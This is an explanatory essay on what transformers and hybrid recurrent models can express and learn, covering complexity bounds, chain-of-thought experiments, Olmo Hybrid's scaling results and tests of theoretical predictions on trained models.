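In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof takes up more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it. This result may seem to conflict with a theory in which transformers cannot reliably keep track of five cups.

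But the theory limits only a single pass, and Claude worked over a great many passes with the help of outside programs. A related project in 2026, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an idea of the scale. Anthropic reports that a team of agents generated about six billion tokens in a little under two weeks. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab that helped build the platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. They generated roughly 6,300 tokens a second, so much of the work must have gone on in parallel. The agents could build on theorems that others had already proved, and Lean, an ordinary program, checked the proofs. Anthropic says that in an earlier project on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced a partial result, Claude used further agents to search for counterexamples and prove the finding again from scratch.

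The proof does not confirm the theory either. The Riemann hypothesis is one statement, and a one-entry table could hold its proof, so no result about TC0 or P could have predicted success or ruled it out. The corresponding general problem, deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most a given length, is NP-complete. If P and NP differ, even polynomially long chains cannot solve every case. The theory gives no way to tell whether a particular famous conjecture is one of the hard cases.

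Experiments that remove the chain are more informative, and they clearly show that the models used what they had written. He and colleagues let four open models reason about problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions, then replaced the reasoning with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, it fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

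It doesn't follow that the problems were too sequential for a single pass, because nobody knows how well a constant-depth circuit could do on them. The same researchers also gave Qwen3 models the A5 problem in words. Without reasoning steps, the models scored 3% or less even on lists of four rearrangements. They did equally badly on addition modulo 60, which doesn't require reasoning steps because a single pass can express it.

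## From what a model can express to what it learns

If no fixed set of weights solves a problem at every length, complete length generalization (solving inputs of any length after training on shorter ones) is impossible. A proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee length generalization, because training may produce other weights. In his Dagstuhl tutorial, Chiang distinguished proofs that use the same weights at every length from proofs whose weights change with the input length. A trained model keeps the same weights for longer inputs, so only the first kind of proof shows that length generalization is possible.

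### Easy to express, slow to learn

Barcelo and colleagues report an example that Gail Weiss, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, brought to the seminar's learnability group. One task is to copy a string, as in abcabc, and the other is to write every letter twice, as in aabbcc. Transformers learn either task easily on its own. When they learn both together, with a first token that identifies the task, they learn the doubling very quickly but take about eight times as long to learn the copying.

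The four-layer models were expressive enough to perform both tasks, since the group sketched a two-layer transformer that can double and copy within the same string. The models also learned both tasks much faster after a warm-up on copying alone. Once a model had learned to double letters, its error on that task stayed near zero for the rest of training. This suggested to the group that training was then searching only among weights that preserve the doubling. The group had not yet checked whether better training settings would remove the delay.

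They also discussed why training might miss a good solution. A solution is *sharp* if small changes to its weights greatly increase the error, and the group guessed that training tends to find less sharp solutions. They proposed building several transformers that track the same system, some with a layer for every update and some with a constant-depth shortcut, and measuring how sharp each one is. If the shortcuts are sharper, that could explain why the transformers trained on A4 × Z5 needed more layers for longer lists, although a constant number should be enough.

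Sabharwal, Weiss, Noah Smith and George Cybenko formed the seminar's "Big Picture" group, which drew up the list of useful kinds of theory that begins with impossibility proofs. They also wanted theory that predicts which designs learn a capability most efficiently. They noted that in most sciences, researchers derive hypotheses from a theory, test them in experiments, and revise the theory. They agreed that this cycle was not yet well established for language models, where researchers run large experiments mostly to improve benchmark scores. A year later, Kolaitis and Sengupta still called relating the formal results to real trained models a central challenge.

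### Building a more expressive model

Ai2 tried to connect expressivity theory to what models learn in practice by building Olmo Hybrid, a language model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both the theory and the experiments. Merrill led the project, while Sabharwal advised on the first experiments and made core contributions to the theory.

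The design follows the *Expressivity Thesis*, proposed in Merrill's 2025 dissertation, which holds that an architecture should be able to represent as many naturalistic problems as possible while remaining trainable and scalable. This contradicts the traditional advice to restrict a model so that it does not fit accidental patterns in its data. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal had suggested that the transformer's limits might help it learn. The thesis relies instead on evidence that deep learning already favours simple solutions. Expressivity still has a limit under the thesis, because an architecture that could solve every problem in P in one pass could not be trained in parallel over long texts, unless NC equals P.

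The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid are a variant of a design called Gated DeltaNet. At each token, they multiply their state by the matrix

α(I − 2βkkᵀ)

and then add new information. The model computes k, a vector of length 1, and the numbers α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, from the text. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and α and β are close to 1, the matrix swaps two entries of the state, which is what the five cups require. Without the factor of 2, the same k would replace both entries with their average, and the model could no longer tell which was which. The factor of 2 allows the matrix to have a negative eigenvalue, meaning that it reverses some direction of the state.

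A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it cannot hold an arbitrarily long list, whereas attention can look up any earlier token. Merrill and colleagues combine recall with state tracking in a problem called *state-based recall*. A program stores a long list of bits and five variables that point to places in it, swaps the variables many times, and then returns the bit that one of them points to. A hybrid can track the pointers with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. Recurrent layers alone cannot store the list, and attention alone cannot track the swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ. With enough padding tokens, a hybrid can solve every problem in NC1, whereas a padded transformer is limited to TC0.

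Small trained models largely behaved as the theory predicts. On swaps alone, the recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the lists grew. On lookup alone, the recurrent model's accuracy fell to 68% with 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%, and the other two had little or no trouble. Only the hybrid stayed essentially perfect on the combined problem. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy with 128 swaps fell to 36% on the swapping task and 57% on the combined one. The researchers helped the models by including intermediate values of the variables in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that models would learn to track swaps from final answers alone.

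### A test with seven billion parameters

Olmo Hybrid 7B closely follows Ai2's transformer Olmo 3 7B, but recurrent layers replace three of every four attention layers. Each model trained on about six trillion tokens, at about the same speed. The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after 49% fewer tokens. It matched the transformer's loss on web text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, after 35% fewer tokens. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the hybrid used the improved data mixture from the larger Olmo 3 32B, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference.

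The advantage did not extend to long reasoning. After further training on worked solutions, the hybrid beat the transformer on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but trailed it on the 2024 AIME (66.2 to 69.6). Nathan Lambert, who led this stage, guesses in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that solutions written by other models may suit some base models better than others. The result means that a model with more expressive layers is not automatically better at reasoning, but it doesn't contradict the expressivity theorems, since both models can do sequential work by writing out their reasoning.

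For a more controlled comparison, the researchers trained transformers, recurrent models and hybrids on the same data at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They recorded the loss L at five amounts of data for each size and fitted the standard formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The transformer therefore needs about (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times as many tokens to make the last term equally small. The parameter coefficients A, 70.1 and 71.8, were too close to distinguish.

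### From a yes-or-no bound to a smooth curve

It is not obvious why the ability to track swaps should help a model learn facts. An expressivity bound gives a yes-or-no answer about one problem, whereas loss falls smoothly and covers all kinds of text. Merrill and colleagues connect the two with the *quantization model*, which Michaud and others proposed in 2023. It assumes that

1. predicting text consists of many separate tasks, and each token depends on one of them;
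2. a few tasks are common and most are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law;
3. a model learns the common tasks first, needing T relevant tokens and C parameters for each.

The model learns each task abruptly, but its loss over all tasks falls smoothly because each new task is slightly rarer than the last.

Merrill and colleagues also assume that a fraction ε of the tasks is inexpressible. A model can still approximate an inexpressible task with a large lookup table for common inputs, but this may take more parameters, C′, and more relevant tokens, T′. A task then needs C + ε(C′ − C) parameters on average.

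Suppose that an expressible task takes C parameters to learn, and that the 10% of tasks that are inexpressible take four times as many. The average task then takes 0.9C + 0.1 × 4C = 1.3C parameters, so the model needs 1.3 times as many parameters as one that can express every task to learn the same number of tasks. If the approximations work as well as exact solutions, the same ratio holds for reaching the same loss. Greater expressivity can thus help with tasks that the old architecture could already express, because it frees parameters for them.

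The measured scaling curves better fit a different version, in which inexpressible tasks need more data but no more parameters. Merrill and colleagues favour this version because the hybrid showed no clear saving in parameters. With a data exponent of 0.22, if 10% of tasks each need four times the data, reaching the same loss takes only about 17% more tokens overall. Those tasks would need nearly 50 times the data to account for the whole gap between 83.7 and 94.9, assuming that the hybrid could express all of them. Nobody has measured ε for real text. The researchers caution against relying on the exact numbers, because the quantization model is a simplification and does not describe how training changes the weights.

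### Evidence against expressivity as the cause

Removing negative eigenvalues badly damaged the hybrid's ability to track swaps but hardly changed how well it predicted text. At 1 billion parameters, its average error on a set of benchmarks was 0.669 bits per byte with negative eigenvalues and 0.667 without them, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. So the ability to swap entries of the state probably isn't what made the hybrid learn faster. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They note that Gated DeltaNet might have some other advantage, such as more stable training, but it might also be able to solve some NC1-complete problems even without negative eigenvalues.

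Hybrids with Mamba2 layers, which the researchers place in TC0, scored 0.698, worse than the transformer. This agrees with the theory, but Mamba2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in more than expressivity. At 760 million parameters, the Mamba2 hybrid also outperformed the transformer, which extra expressivity cannot explain.

The statistical evidence for better scaling is also mixed. The difference in B is clear only when the exponents are fixed. When the researchers let them vary, the hybrid's projected loss at 10^22 training operations was 0.042 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. Ai2 said in its announcement that the differences between coefficients in this fit were not statistically conclusive. The projection that a 70-billion-parameter hybrid would need 1.9 times fewer tokens is therefore quite uncertain.

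In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) looked for the source of the advantage by comparing how well the two 7B models predicted each token of the same texts. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 4% more probability when that token was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and about 2% more when it was a function word, such as "of". Its lead almost disappeared when the token completed a phrase that had already appeared, which attention can copy.

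The pattern fits the idea that recurrent layers help a model keep track of what a text is about, but most of it does not test the limits of what a transformer can express. In one experiment, the models read a description of two people with different attributes and later had to answer which person had one of them. The hybrid did better, even though a transformer can easily express this task because nothing changes between the description and the question. Hybrids may therefore be better at learning to use information that both architectures can represent.

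### Testing the predictions on other tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Awni Altabaa of Yale and two researchers at Microsoft compared seven theories with the behaviour of trained models on 19 tasks. They labelled each task easy or hard according to each theory, then ran three experiments. In the first, they trained small transformers on inputs of up to 256 items. In the second, they trained others on up to 32 items and tested them on up to 256. In the third, they gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. They counted a task as solved if a model scored at least 90% after an adjustment for guessing.

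The researchers labelled every task in TC0 easy. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not imply this, since it only says which problems a transformer cannot solve. Splitting the results by label shows the difference:

| Experiment | TC0 tasks that models solved | Tasks thought to be outside TC0 that models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing at the same length | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| Testing on longer inputs | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
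| Pretrained models without reasoning | 2 of 15 | 2 of 2 |

Membership in TC0 is thus a poor guide to what a transformer will learn. The two successes in the last column are weak evidence for the bound, because both tasks ask whether a path joins two points of a network, and small transformers failed even with eight points, where the bound does not rule out success. With reasoning allowed, GPT-5 solved most task settings up to 128 items, the largest size tested, as expected if intermediate steps make up for the limits of a single pass.

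Several of the theories correctly predict that transformers will fail at parity, but they wrongly attribute the failure to limited expressive power. With eight bits, the small transformers got only 50% to 59% of their own training examples right. There are only 256 strings of that length, and a small table could hold all the answers, so the problem must lie in training. The researchers favour an explanation based on *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity this is every bit, and Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that high sensitivity makes a transformer's solutions sharp and therefore hard for training to find.

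The most accurate theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs can gather information from earlier tokens only by counting how many meet some condition. The theory correctly predicted the results for 16 of 19 tasks in the first experiment and 13 of 16 in the second. But it wrongly classified as hard the important task of finding an earlier occurrence of a token and reporting what came next. Attention can do this by searching for particular content, an ability C-RASP leaves out.

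### Do learned chains of thought generalize?

C-RASP also casts doubt on how much of chain of thought's expressive power a model can learn through training. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with chain of thought can simulate a Turing machine, but they did not prove that it can learn the simulation from short examples. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied an idealized learner that fits all its training examples and prefers simple solutions. Earlier work had shown that such a learner generalizes to longer inputs on problems that C-RASP can express.

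They proved that if a C-RASP program can write the whole chain using a fixed set of tokens, the problem it solves is in TC0. Their idealised learner will therefore keep failing on sufficiently long inputs for problems outside TC0, no matter how long the training examples are. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the five-cup problem is one of these, even when the model writes out every row.

The difficulty is finding the right information in a long text. To write the 500th row of cups, a model has to find the 500th swap, and the rule it learned for matching positions on short lists may not work on a list that long. Merrill and Sabharwal's Turing machine adds another difficulty, because the model must find the *latest* symbol written to a cell among many earlier ones.

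Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing what the model writes. They give each cell of the tape its own label, a *signpost token*, so the model can find the cell by matching labels. They also record each change as a pair of old and new values. If a cell changes from blank to A, from A to B, and from B back to A, the record contains two changes to A and one away from it. The model can work out by counting that the cell contains A, without knowing which change came last. With this format, their idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length, and the chain is only a constant factor longer than the computation.

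This solution requires a new token for every extra cell, so a model with a fixed vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could label at most 50,000 cells this way. The solution can still help at practical lengths. Transformers that Kraus and colleagues trained from scratch did not generalize to longer chains on parity, logical formulas or rearrangements, and the new format improved their results. Similar changes to prompts helped existing models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

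The theorem depends on the idealised learner, and real training may behave differently. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion, but it describes the experimental evidence as mixed, noting that several earlier studies found limited generalization even when models did well at their training lengths.
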